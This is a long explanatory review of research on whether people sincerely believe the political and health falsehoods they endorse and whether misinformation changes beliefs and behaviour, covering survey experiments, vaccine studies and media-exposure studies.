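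To test whether people share false stories to prove their commitment, researchers could vary both the audience and the story. If people mainly want to prove their commitment, they should prefer the wilder of two stories when their own side is watching and doesn't yet know them well, and lose interest in it when they can share only anonymously. A reminder that the story is false should make little difference. If people are merely inattentive, the reminder should matter more than the audience.

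Who Nora tells would also suggest whether she believes the story. She is probably not trying to warn anyone if she posts it to the group but never mentions it to her sister, who is about to have the vaccine. If she rings her sister and begs her to cancel the appointment, she probably believes it.

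## Whether people believe the false things they endorse

A pollster can ask Nora whether the hospital hid deaths from the vaccine and record that she said yes, but he can't listen in on her calls to her sister. She may believe the story. She may have given it little thought until he asked, and guessed yes because it sounds like something a hospital would do. Or she may think it's false and say yes anyway to show what she thinks of hospitals. Political scientists call this last case expressive responding.

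If many people respond expressively, polls exaggerate how many believe falsehoods. Malka and Adelman point out in *Expressive Survey Responding* that an answer is expressive in this sense only if it is insincere. If Nora believes the story because she dislikes hospitals, her reasons may be poor, but the pollster has recorded her belief correctly.

### A question anyone can answer by looking

On the first full day of Donald Trump's presidency in 2017, his press secretary claimed that the inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever. Photographs showed a much larger crowd at Barack Obama's inauguration in 2009. Over the next two days, Schaffner and Luks surveyed 1,388 American adults about a photograph of each crowd (*This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, 2017). They asked half the respondents which photograph came from which inauguration, and the other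 half which photograph had more people in it.

| Wrong answers | Trump voters | Clinton voters | Non-voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inauguration is which? | 41% | 8% | 21% |
| Which photograph has more people? | 15% | 2% | 3% |

A Trump voter who had never seen the photographs could sincerely guess that the bigger crowd was Trump's, but nobody who looked at them could sincerely think that the smaller crowd had more people. Two or three per cent of the other respondents also got this wrong, presumably through carelessness. Subtracting that error rate from the Trump voters' rate leaves 12 or 13 per cent of Trump voters who seem to have given a false answer on purpose.

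The gap between Trump and Clinton voters was 33 points on the question about inaugurations and 13 points on the question about numbers. If anyone who would give a false answer about what they can see would also mislabel the photographs, expressive responding accounts for at least 13 of the 33 points. It could account for more, since some people may give a false answer only when it is less obviously false.

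According to Malka and Adelman, the gap was 13 points overall, but 9 points among people without a college education and 25 among those with one. Educated respondents were probably more likely to have heard about the dispute and to see what the question was really about.

Ross and Levy (2023) repeated the study more than two years after the inauguration and found the same pattern with a smaller difference, which they report in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*. Dolan (2024) reports in *Expressive responding* that their 1,018 participants answered in October 2019, and that strong Republicans chose the wrong photograph more often than people who only leaned Republican. People who chose it were also more likely to agree that Obama is the Antichrist. This may mean that outlandish claims attract expressive answers, but people who click without reading would also tend to get both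 questions wrong.

The photographs provide the clearest evidence that some people knowingly give false answers to support their side. But the method works only when respondents can see the truth for themselves, and most disputed claims, including Nora's about the hospital, can't be checked that way.

### Paying for correct answers

When the truth isn't visible, researchers can pay people to give it. Suppose a pollster offers Nora m dollars for a correct answer. She thinks her honest answer has a chance p of being right, and the answer that makes hospitals look bad has a smaller chance q. Giving the hostile answer then costs her, on average,

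m(p − q)

Suppose a survey pays a respondent $1 for a correct answer, and she thinks the hostile answer has a 0.1 chance of being correct and the other answer a 0.9 chance. Giving the hostile answer then costs her 80 cents on average, so she will give it only if the satisfaction is worth more to her than 80 cents. If she is unsure, and puts the chances at 0.45 and 0.55, it costs her 10 cents. Payment therefore gives people who know their answer is false a stronger reason to change it than people who are nearly guessing.

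Two teams used payments to study the partisan gap, which is the difference between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked Americans about figures such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. They measured how much more often people made errors that flattered their party than errors that didn't. Some respondents received $1 or $2 for each correct answer, and others only read a message asking them to be as accurate as they could. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, paid for correct answers too, and in one condition also paid people who chose "don't know". They measured the gap as a percentage of the answer scale. Malka and Adelman collect the results of both:

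| Study | Treatment | Gap without it | Gap with it | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior and colleagues, 2004 survey | Payment | 12.9 | 8.1 | 37% |
| Prior and colleagues, 2008 survey | Payment | 9.9 | 3.8 | 62% |
| Prior and colleagues, 2008 survey | Request for accuracy | 9.9 | 3.4 | 66% |
| Bullock and colleagues, first study | Chance of a prize | 11.8 | 5.3 | 55% |
| Bullock and colleagues, second study | Payment | 14.5 | 5.8 | 60% |
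| Bullock and colleagues, second study | Payment, including for "don't know" | 14.5 | 2.8 | 81% |

The 2004 result fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The 2008 figures come from questions that didn't mention President George W. Bush. When the questions did mention him, neither payment nor a request for accuracy reduced the gap. In Bullock's first study, a request for accuracy made no significant difference either.

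Prior and colleagues called their findings "good news for democracy", because people who know unwelcome facts can still use them when they vote. But the gap between partisans' answers can shrink without anyone having lied. Prior and colleagues give the example of a Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate and assumes it is high because a Republican is president. If she has a reason to be accurate, she may think again and give a less partisan figure. Her first answer was a lazy guess, and she believed it as much as people believe any guess.

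Bullock's results fit this explanation well. Payment for correct answers narrowed the gap between the parties but didn't make people more accurate. If they had known the truth and hidden it, their accuracy should have improved. When "don't know" also earned money, people chose it about half the time, and Bullock and colleagues scored it as a neutral answer. If a random half of respondents move to a neutral score, the gap halves even if nobody else changes their answer. Half of 5.8 is 2.9, almost exactly the 2.8 in the table. The extra reduction probably reflects how many people knew they were guessing, but it doesn't show that they had been insincere.

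The questions were also easy cases, because few Americans have strong feelings about matters like the exact size of the federal debt, and the gaps were small to begin with. Malka and Adelman compare these studies with later ones by Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar, who asked about bitter disputes such as climate change and illegal voting. Most of those gaps were between 30 and 50 points, and payment shrank them by about a third. On questions about COVID-19, the gaps were as large as 50 points, and payment did not shrink them.

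Even the third may be too high, because people may give the answer they think the researcher believes. If a pollster offers Nora a dollar for the right answer about the hospital, she may say that it hid nothing and still believe the story.

### The 2020 election

In *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, Graham and Yair (2022) got around this problem by letting people bet on predictions tied to the false claim that fraud cost Trump the 2020 election. Trump's allies predicted that proof of the fraud would keep him in office, and later that it would return him to office by the end of August 2021. Each bet depended only on who was president on the date in question, so a Republican who distrusted the researchers had no reason to care what the researchers believed.

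The same series of surveys, with 13,897 responses in all, used several other methods. One was a request to answer honestly. Another added a warning that researchers sometimes find that people choose answers they don't believe.

A third was a list experiment, which hides each person's answer. Some respondents saw four statements about the election, such as "I voted in the election", and others saw the same four plus "Joe Biden only won the election due to voter fraud". Both groups said only how many statements they agreed with. The average was 1.17 in the four-statement group and 1.46 in the five-statement group. The difference before rounding is 0.28, so about 28 per cent of all respondents agreed that Biden won by fraud.

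Republicans answered as follows:

| Method | Ordinary question | With the method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for honesty (belief from 0 to 1) | 0.404 | 0.399 | 1% |
| Request with warning (belief from 0 to 1) | 0.404 | 0.423 | none |
| List experiment (agree) | 55.0% | 52.7% | 4% |
| Bet in November 2020 (Trump will stay president) | 26.6% | 20.9% | 21% |
| Bet in July 2021 (Trump will return by September) | 14.9% | 14.5% | 3% |

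Only the reduction in November 2020 was statistically significant. Some people might have said the election was stolen to make the point that there had been a lot of fraud, or that electing Biden was the wrong decision, so Graham and Yair let some respondents say one of those things first. Republicans given this chance endorsed the claim of a stolen election just as strongly. Neither the requests nor the list noticeably narrowed the gap between the parties. It stayed at about 26 per cent of the scale after the request for honesty, and was 44 points in the list experiment compared with 46 for the direct question.

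Each method could miss some insincerity. Someone who wants to mislead a pollster can ignore a request for honesty. The list experiment is too imprecise to rule out a true reduction of around 12 points. The bets were for a single drawing, either $100 among one thousand people or $500 among five thousand, so a ticket was worth only about ten cents, and some people may have given up that much to stay loyal.

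The July bet also can't distinguish careless answers from sincere ones, because careless people don't change their answers for money. In the group without money at stake, 7.6 per cent of Democrats predicted Trump's return. Hardly any of them can have meant it, so many were probably answering carelessly. If as many Republicans were careless, about half of the 14.9 per cent who predicted his return weren't expressing a belief. Graham and Yair's estimate that more than 90 per cent of these Republicans were sincere is therefore too high.

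The evidence about belief in the main claim, that Biden won because of fraud, is stronger, since people gave similar answers under different methods and when asked twice within about two weeks. About half of the Republicans who endorsed the claim said it was "definitely" true, and half said "probably". When asked again, the "definitely" group averaged 0.91 on the scale from 0 to 1, and the "probably" group averaged 0.63. By comparison, Republicans who had been completely confident that millions of people voted illegally in 2016 averaged only 0.64 when asked again. People who only meant to show support for their side could also answer consistently, but the tests make it likely that most endorsers thought the election was stolen and that about half of them had real doubts.

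### Beliefs that people keep apart from action

Someone can bet on a claim in good faith and still not act as though it were true. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber distinguishes two ways of holding a belief. Intuitive beliefs come from perception and from inferences we make without noticing, and they guide what we do. Someone who sees a car coming steps back. We accept reflective beliefs for a reason, such as trust in whoever told us, and we can affirm and defend them without acting on them. A student may accept her physics teacher's claim that a table is mostly empty space and still put her cup on it without hesitation.

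Unlike an expressive answer, a reflective belief can be sincere. If someone offered the student money for the right answer about the table, she would say that it is mostly empty space. Payments and bets can show whether people mean what they say, but not whether the belief guides their behaviour.

Mercier uses the distinction in *Not Born Yesterday* to explain Pizzagate, a rumour from the 2016 election campaign that prominent Democrats were abusing children in the basement of Comet Ping Pong, a pizza restaurant in Washington. Polls suggested that millions of Americans thought it was true. Mercier argues that people who had seen evidence of children locked in a basement would call the police or try to get them out, but almost none of those who accepted the rumour did either. One of them left the restaurant a one-star review, as a customer might after bad service. Mercier concludes that most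 of them held the belief reflectively.

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Mercier makes a similar point about fear. An employee who sees her boss shredding documents will probably keep quiet for fear of losing her job. People who say that the CIA organized the 9/11 attacks publicly accuse an organization they describe as murderous and all-powerful, and don't seem to expect it to harm them.

Inaction is weaker evidence than this suggests, because people often do nothing about terrible things they sincerely believe. Most of us know that children are dying of preventable diseases and carry on with our day. Some Pizzagate believers may also have been only 60 per cent sure. Doubt would explain why they didn't storm the restaurant, but it doesn't explain well why they didn't ring the police, since a 10 per cent chance that children are in danger is enough to justify a phone call. A better explanation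 is that the rumour accused powerful people, so believers may have expected the police to cover it up.

Mercier and Altay (2022), in *Do Cultural Misbeliefs Cause Costly Behavior?*, extend the argument to rumours and conspiracy theories in general. They argue that people hold most of these beliefs reflectively and that they rarely cause costly behaviour directly. As Mercier does with vaccine refusal, they argue that the behaviour comes first, because different cultures justify the same behaviour with different false beliefs. When a false belief does affect what people do, as with the restaurant review, the effects are usually milder than if people held it intuitively.

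This argument could easily become circular. If we call a belief intuitive whenever someone acts on it and reflective whenever nobody does, no behaviour could count against the theory. To test it, we need to know what else a believer would do, feel or avoid.

### Three hard cases

In December 2016 Edgar Maddison Welch drove from North Carolina to Comet Ping Pong with a rifle, intending to free children he believed were held there. He fired it inside the restaurant, found no children and surrendered to the police. Welch did what Mercier says an intuitive believer would do, and he gave up once he had looked. Because he was one man among the millions who endorsed the rumour, his case is consistent with the claim that such beliefs *rarely* lead to action that involves personal sacrifice. But when a rumour reaches millions of people, someone could be killed even if only a few believe it in this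 way, and we can't use the theory to predict who those few will be.

The attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 is harder to explain as the actions of a few exceptional people. Thousands took part at considerable risk to themselves, which fits a belief that the election had been stolen and that Congress was about to make the theft final. As with Pizzagate, far more people endorsed the claim and stayed at home, but most of them lived far from Washington and may have thought they could do nothing.

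Malka and Adelman suggest that many of the attackers had expressive motives. They may have gained more from acting on their political identity alongside people like them than from the small chance of keeping Trump in office. *Whose house?*, a study of videos from seven social media platforms, describes how participants filmed themselves to present their actions as patriotic. They probably wanted an audience, but they may also have sincerely believed they were defending their country and so had no reason to hide.

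Malka and Adelman draw a broader lesson from the attack. Even if a Trump supporter says the election was stolen without believing it, the loyalty that made him say so may also make him act. They cite an experiment by Andrea Robbett and Peter Matthews in which people were paid for correct answers to political questions. When each person's own answer decided the payment, the partisan gap was about 5 points. When a majority vote decided it, the gap was about 13 points, because one person's loyal but wrong answer was unlikely to lose anyone money. Real elections are more like the majority vote. So an insincere answer can predict behaviour well, but it then measures loyalty, and pollsters should still not count it as a belief.

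Vaccine refusal is the hardest case for Mercier and Altay, because it is common and can be harmful. Someone who refuses a vaccine after hearing that it kills people is acting as an intuitive believer would. Mercier and Altay can reply that the reluctance came first, so the claim may not have caused the refusal. But we can also ask whether the person acts on the belief in other ways. Suppose Nora refuses the vaccine and says that the hospital kills patients and hides the bodies. If she believes this intuitively, she should be afraid to take her son there with a broken arm. If she takes him without worrying, she probably holds the story reflectively, even if her distrust of the vaccine itself is intuitive. A vaguer belief that the vaccine is unsafe would pass this test easily, since it implies only that she should avoid the vaccine.

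Behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic also fits sincere belief. Malka and Adelman describe a study by Hunt Allcott and colleagues in which Democrats predicted more infections than Republicans did, and paying people for accuracy didn't narrow the difference. Phone location data showed that people in Republican counties also did less social distancing. This behaviour was consistent with the beliefs people stated, though the data can't show that those beliefs caused it.

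### Which endorsements are sincere

Deliberately false answers seem to be most common when a question is an obvious test of loyalty and ignoring the truth has no consequences for the respondent, as with the inauguration photographs. Even there, 85 per cent of Trump voters chose the right photograph. Partisan answers about economic statistics are mostly guesses, and people will often admit this if given the option. Most people who endorse a claim at the centre of a long and bitter dispute, such as the one over the 2020 election, seem to believe it, though many are unsure. Many lurid stories about secret crimes probably belong in a fourth group, which people sincerely accept but seldom act on. The evidence for this group is the thinnest, because it rests mostly on believers' inaction.

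However, the subject of a question is not enough to tell whether people believe their answers. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Matthew Graham with more than 2,800 Americans in spring 2025. They predicted economic figures that the government had not yet published, so nobody could look up the answers. Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations when no payment was offered and by 0.38 when a correct prediction earned $2. This reduction in the gap was not statistically significant, although people offered the bonus spent longer on the questions and searched for more information. Graham adds that about 40 per cent of earlier published tests also found no expressive responding.

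What a person means by the same answer can also change over time. Garrett, Bond and Nisbet (2025), in *Self-Reported Exposure and Beliefs About Misinformation Across a U.S. Presidential Election Cycle*, note that researchers have paid little attention to this change. When Nora first says that the hospital hid deaths, she may only want to annoy a pollster who sounds like a doctor. If she repeats the claim to her friends for a year, and they keep sending her stories that seem to confirm it, she may come to believe it and even start driving her son to a different hospital.

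## Whether false content changes beliefs and behaviour

If Nora starts driving her son to a different hospital, the stories may be the reason. But her distrust of doctors could explain both why she reads such stories and why she avoids the old hospital. Psychologists debated this possibility in the journal *American Psychologist* in 2025 and 2026.

### What each side grants

Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why misinformation must not be ignored* that misinformation changes important beliefs and behaviours, and that it isn't rare under a reasonably inclusive definition. They are responding to claims that it is too rare to be a serious concern and that it has no causal influence on notable political outcomes or behaviour.

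In their commentary, Altay and Mercier agree that misinformation should not be ignored and that it shapes the specific form false beliefs take. But they think deeper problems, such as polarization and widespread mistrust, explain why people consume and accept false content and why they behave in ways that others blame on it. On this view, a large audience for vaccine rumours is a useful sign of such problems.

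Tay and colleagues accept that such problems make people believe misinformation, but reply that misinformation can also make the problems worse, and that this indirect influence is part of its total effect.

Both sides therefore accept that distrust makes people receptive to false stories and that the stories influence their beliefs. They disagree about whether the stories also change people's behaviour beyond what distrust alone would cause.

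The concession about form may matter more than Altay and Mercier allow. Nora's distrust of doctors doesn't determine which medical advice she rejects. If she reads stories about the measles vaccine, she may refuse it but still let a doctor treat her son's asthma. If the stories are about asthma inhalers, she may refuse those but accept the vaccine. The danger to her son differs, though her distrust is the same. Content makes no difference to behaviour only if people would act much the same whichever story they heard.

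### One pattern with three explanations

A common cause can mislead, as in this invented example. Of 1,000 people, 200 distrust doctors. Half of the distrustful people read false vaccine stories, as do 5 per cent of the rest. Whether or not they read the stories, 60 per cent of the distrustful people refuse the vaccine, compared with 5 per cent of the rest.

The 140 readers are 100 distrustful people and 40 others, and 62 of them (60 + 2) refuse, or 44 per cent. Of the 860 non-readers, 98 (60 + 38) refuse, or 11 per cent. Readers refuse about four times as often as non-readers, although reading has no effect on anyone.

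Now suppose that reading does raise every reader's chance of refusing by 5 percentage points. Seven more readers refuse, which brings their rate to 49 per cent, 38 points above the rate for non-readers. An analyst who mistook this whole gap for an effect of reading would attribute 53 refusals to the stories instead of 7.

The indirect influence that Tay and colleagues describe can work through a feedback loop. Suppose reading the stories never changes anyone's decision directly, but each year a tenth of the readers who trusted doctors stop trusting them. They then read and refuse at the same rates as other distrustful people, and nobody regains trust. Four people lose trust in the first year. After ten years, 239 people are distrustful instead of 200, more people read the stories, and 182 people refuse instead of 160.

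| | Readers who refuse | Non-readers who refuse | Total refusals | Refusals due to the stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause only | 44% | 11% | 160 | 0 |
| Small direct effect added | 49% | 11% | 167 | 7 |
| Feedback loop after ten years, no direct effect | 47% | 13% | 182 | 22 |

The feedback loop causes the most refusals but is the hardest to detect. It produces a gap of 34 points between readers and non-readers, almost the same as the 33 points that distrust alone produces. Researchers often compare equally distrustful people to remove distrust as a common cause, but here that comparison would show no effect of reading, because it leaves out the distrust that the stories created. Gitlin's objection to studies of short-term effects applies in the same way.

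Some people may spread false content to create uncertainty rather than to persuade others of a particular claim. Ecker, Spearing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misinformation as strategy* that this strategic use has become more prominent and that it undermines trust in institutions.

### Repetition and searching

Researchers can avoid the common-cause problem by choosing at random who sees a false story. Van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, reviewed such experiments along with other research. They conclude that misinformation typically has very large effects on beliefs, modest effects on attitudes and small effects on intentions, and that few studies measure behaviour directly. Van der Linden also co-wrote the reply to Altay and Mercier, so this pattern does not come from someone inclined to play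 down the problem.

Repetition alone can make a claim more believable. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. In a typical study, people read a set of statements and later rate the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. They rate the repeated statements as truer than the new ones by about 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement seems truer than about 64 per cent of new ones.

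Repeating a statement makes people more likely to believe it, which demand-side accounts don't predict. Repetition gives people no new reason to believe a statement, and many of the statements tested are trivia that nobody particularly wants to believe. The leading explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. The effect persists when researchers pay people to be accurate and when people already know the relevant facts, but it doesn't reliably occur with extremely implausible statements.

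Repetition also makes claims that resemble Nora's seem truer, but only slightly. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, asked 296 Americans how interesting they found 36 false statements, half of them about conspiracies. The participants then rated the truth of these statements and 36 new ones on a scale from 1 to 6. Repeated conspiracy statements averaged 2.91 and new ones 2.83. For trivia, the averages were 2.95 and 2.80. They had matched the two kinds of statement for plausibility, and in their main analysis the effect of repetition did not differ significantly between them. Nora may see her story many times, but van der Linden and colleagues note that the first few exposures add the most belief, so we can't multiply the effect of one repetition by fifty.

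People can also come to believe a false story while trying to check it. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments. In the first, the researchers asked Americans to judge recent news articles and encouraged a random half to search online first. Searching raised the chance that someone would rate a false or misleading article as true by 5.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 19 per cent.

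In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched for information about it, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6 per cent called it true after searching, while only 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly called it true switched to false. The effect was similar when other people searched for the same articles three to six months later, after fact-checkers had had more time to respond.

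For the last experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their Google results. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources. Publishers of false stories often copy one another and use distinctive phrases, so a search for such a phrase may return only more copies. The supply of misleading pages influenced what participants believed even though they were trying to find out what was true. Their own choices may have mattered too, since people who find a story plausible may choose search terms that lead to those pages.

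Searching doesn't always have this effect. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, a smaller study, 104 people watched misleading videos, and their ratings of the videos' credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9 after they searched online. Aslett and colleagues also found that searching made people more likely to believe true stories from low-quality sources. People's beliefs after a search seem to depend largely on the results.

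### Vaccination intentions

If Nora becomes more confident that the hospital hid deaths, she may still keep her vaccination appointment. The best-known experiment on whether misinformation changes people's intent to vaccinate is *Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation* (Loomba et al., 2021). In September 2020, Sahil Loomba and colleagues showed people in Britain and the United States five pieces of misinformation about COVID vaccines. Among those who had said they would definitely accept a vaccine, the misinformation reduced intent by about 6 percentage points in each country.

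*Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for caution about the study by Loomba's team. No COVID vaccine was available at the time, so the decision was hypothetical. The team also asked participants after each item whether it made them less inclined to get vaccinated, which may have encouraged them to say yes.

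De Saint Laurent and colleagues ran experiments in June and July 2021 with people who had not yet had a COVID vaccine. In one, 1,269 participants read three headlines. For some participants, one headline was an invented story for or against the vaccines, such as a report that a Pfizer whistleblower had been in a suspicious fatal crash. The false headlines had no significant effect on intentions to get vaccinated.

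In another experiment, with 1,548 participants, some people saw the same false headline twice, a few days apart. Those who saw an anti-vaccine headline twice rated it more accurate than those who saw it once (2.56 versus 2.18 on a five-point scale), but their intention to get vaccinated did not fall. Across the experiment, people's accuracy ratings for the false headlines had almost no correlation with their intentions.

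Timing could explain part of the difference from Loomba's result, since many people had already made up their minds by the summer of 2021. The experiments by de Saint Laurent and colleagues were also too small to detect a slight change. The team chose sample sizes to reliably detect differences of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation or more, which is nearly half a point on their seven-point scale. They would probably have missed the effect of a headline that put off one or two people in every hundred.

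*Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) had enough participants to look for effects of that size. It is also the source of the earlier comparison between misleading news reports and outright fabrications. According to VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*, 8,603 Americans answered questions about vaccination before and after seeing either a neutral post or one of 40 false items that fact-checkers had debunked. Seeing one false item reduced vaccination intentions by an average of 1.5 percentage points. The effect did not differ significantly by party or by prior willingness to get vaccinated, although a simple demand-side account would predict little effect on people who already wanted the vaccine.

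In a second experiment, 10,122 people saw items from a set of 90 widely shared vaccine articles, some of them false. The best predictor of an article's effect was how strongly its headline implied that the vaccine was harmful. Once Allen and colleagues took this into account, the effects of true and false headlines did not differ significantly.

They then combined these effects with data on how many people saw each link on Facebook in early 2021. A rough calculation shows how this works. The 8.7 million views of flagged links, spread over 233 million American users, work out at about 0.037 views per user. If each view lowers intentions by 1.5 points, the average reduction is

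0.037 × 1.5 ≈ 0.06 percentage points

This is close to the 0.05 points that Allen and colleagues estimated link by link. They estimated 2.28 points for sceptical content that fact-checkers had not flagged. According to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, more than 50 million users saw one *Chicago Tribune* article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID vaccination. The article had over six times as many views as all the flagged links combined.

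Each view of a flagged falsehood had more effect than a view of an unflagged link, but the total effect of flagged falsehoods was small because few people saw them. If ten times as many people had seen them, the same method would give an estimate about ten times as large.

Allen and colleagues estimate that about 3 million more Americans would have been vaccinated without the sceptical content. This figure leaves out videos, photographs and text posts, so it could be too low. It could also be too high, because people in a survey pay attention to headlines they might scroll past on Facebook, and they report their intentions before the effect has had time to fade.

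### From belief to action

Intentions differ from behaviour, and beliefs are even further removed from it. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* (Lee and Albarracín, 2025) reports an average correlation of 0.17 between beliefs and behaviour, so differences in belief account for about 3 per cent of the variation in behaviour (0.17² ≈ 0.03).

A correlation of 0.17 can matter in practice, even though it explains only about three per cent of the variance. If half of a population believed a rumour and half refused a vaccine, a correlation of 0.17 between believing and refusing would mean that 58.5 per cent of believers refused, compared with 41.5 per cent of non-believers. A common cause could produce that gap, so we can't infer from it how many people refused because of the rumour.

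The correlation between belief and behaviour also varies with the kind of belief. Beliefs about the consequences of an action, such as "this vaccine causes severe side effects", have an average correlation of 0.30 with behaviour. Beliefs that something exists, including beliefs in conspiracies, average 0.12. Lee and Albarracín explain this by the number of steps between the belief and a decision. If Nora thinks the vaccine will make her ill, she has an immediate reason to refuse it. If she thinks drug companies invented the pandemic, she must also conclude that the disease isn't dangerous, and from that, that she doesn't need the vaccine.

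This fits the finding that headlines had an effect to the extent that they implied harm. It also suggests that Mercier's favourite examples, such as Pizzagate, are the kind of false belief least likely to affect behaviour. A story about deaths from a vaccine is different because it describes something that might happen to the reader.

The direct evidence on behaviour is thinner. Adams et al. (2023) reviewed work from many disciplines in *(Why) Is Misinformation a Problem?* and found only weak evidence of a causal link between misinformation and behaviour. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a study of 166 countries in which more foreign disinformation on social media was associated with lower vaccination rates. But countries where trust in government is falling may attract more disinformation and also vaccinate less.

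They also cite an Italian study that found that media coverage of the false link between the MMR vaccine and autism reduced childhood immunization. The study was quasi-experimental, meaning it used differences in exposure that researchers had not assigned. It is closer to the evidence that Altay and Mercier's critics need because it concerns real vaccinations and a specific false claim.

De Saint Laurent and colleagues describe a study of voting in South Tyrol, a mainly German-speaking province of Italy, that used language differences between areas to estimate exposure to fake news. It found no significant effect on the populist vote. Both results are plausible. The claim that a vaccine causes autism bears directly on the one decision a parent has to make, whereas a voter has many reasons to prefer a party, and one more false story may not change that preference.

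Behaviour can also come before belief, as Mercier argues. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that people's behaviour during the pandemic predicted whether they later believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Someone who had ignored the rules might find it convenient to believe that the virus was a hoax. The same meta-analysis found that conspiracy beliefs had a small effect on behaviour, so this evidence supports influence in both directions.

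### Two Fox News hosts

Some of the best evidence on behaviour comes from television. In early 2020, the two most popular cable news shows in the United States were both on Fox News. Tucker Carlson warned his viewers about COVID-19 from early February, while Sean Hannity at first dismissed the danger and gradually changed position from late February.

Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Misinformation During a Pandemic*, compared places where more people watched Hannity with places where more people watched Carlson. Both shows were on Fox, a conservative network, so this avoids much of the political difference between Fox viewers and everyone else. Places that favoured Hannity had more COVID cases and deaths early in the pandemic.

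Hannity's viewers might still have been more careless to begin with. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore used differences in local sunset times. People tend to watch television after dark, so sunset affects which show gets the larger audience for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinion of the virus. They again found that greater exposure to Hannity was associated with more cases and deaths. The difference in cases began to shrink in mid-March, after Hannity had changed his tone.

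The results don't show what any individual viewer did, and they depend on the assumption that sunset times affected infections only through television. They also concern a host who played down a danger, so they are not a test of one false claim. But distrust or ideology alone can't easily explain why two shows with such similar audiences had different outcomes.

A few viewers who took fewer precautions could infect people who never watched the show, so the deaths do not imply that Hannity changed most viewers' behaviour. A small change in behaviour can have a large effect on health, which is easy to overlook when researchers report only the average change in individuals.

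People had chosen to watch these shows. *Opinions as Facts* (2022), a later paper by the same four economists, reports that people across the political spectrum choose opinion programmes over ordinary news even when they could earn a lot of money by learning the facts. So for this audience, the selection claim can be right even if the small-effect claim is wrong.

### Changing what people watch and follow

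An audience's long-standing political attitudes should be harder to move than its opinion of a new virus. In *Bias in Cable News* (2017), Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu used differences in Fox News's channel number to study how watching the network affects voting. Cable companies give the same channel different numbers in different places, and people watch a channel more when its number is low. They estimate that when a lower number led people to watch Fox News for an extra 2.5 minutes a week, the extra viewing raised the Republican share of these viewers' votes by 0.3 percentage points.

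That effect is small, but so is the change in viewing. We can't assume the effect would be proportionally larger for someone who watches ten hours a week, since regular viewers may already agree with most of what they hear. Still, the study suggests that slanted news can affect votes as well as reflect them.

For *Consuming cross-cutting media causes learning and moderates attitudes*, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid a random group of regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour in September 2020 to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week instead. These viewers learned more about events that Fox had covered less, and some of their attitudes changed. For example, they became more supportive of voting by mail.

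Two months later, most of the differences had faded and the viewers had largely gone back to Fox News. This could mean that watching CNN for a month had only a shallow effect. But if Fox News had been influencing them all along, we would also expect their old views to return when they resumed watching it.

Social media experiments have found similar changes in how people feel about their political opponents. In *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity*, Steve Rathje and colleagues paid Twitter users to stop following highly partisan accounts. The users' hostility towards the other party fell and was still lower months later.

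*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) reports an experiment run during the 2024 US election campaign, in which a browser extension reordered posts on X. When people saw fewer posts that expressed hostility to opponents or to democratic norms, their feelings towards the other party warmed by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and when they saw more, their feelings cooled by a similar amount.

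Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned users to X's algorithmic feed or to a chronological one for several weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on some current issues. People who switched away from it did not become less conservative, possibly in part because the algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing in the chronological feed. An experiment that only removes a source of influence could therefore miss an effect the source has already had.

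These experiments count against the broader idea that media can only reinforce what audiences already think. But they can't show how much of the change came from misinformation, because partisan accounts and cable channels mix falsehoods with opinion, selective reporting and accurate news.

### Slow effects and forced exposure

Most experiments on false content show people one or a few items and question them within minutes. Such an experiment can't show how effects build up. Suppose Nora reads one hostile story a week, that each lowers her trust in doctors by 1 point, and that a share r of the accumulated loss remains when the next story arrives. Over time, her total loss approaches

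1/(1 − r)

The total loss approaches 2 points if half of the loss remains each week, and 10 points if 90 per cent remains. An experiment that measures Nora's trust just after a single story would record a loss of 1 point in both cases.

Researchers could learn more by following people for years, but they often lack the data. *Misinformed about misinformation* points out that platforms have been reluctant to share data with independent researchers, who face great pressure to prove or disprove that misinformation has an effect. Some experiments would also be unethical, such as showing false vaccine stories to a randomly chosen group of parents for ten years.

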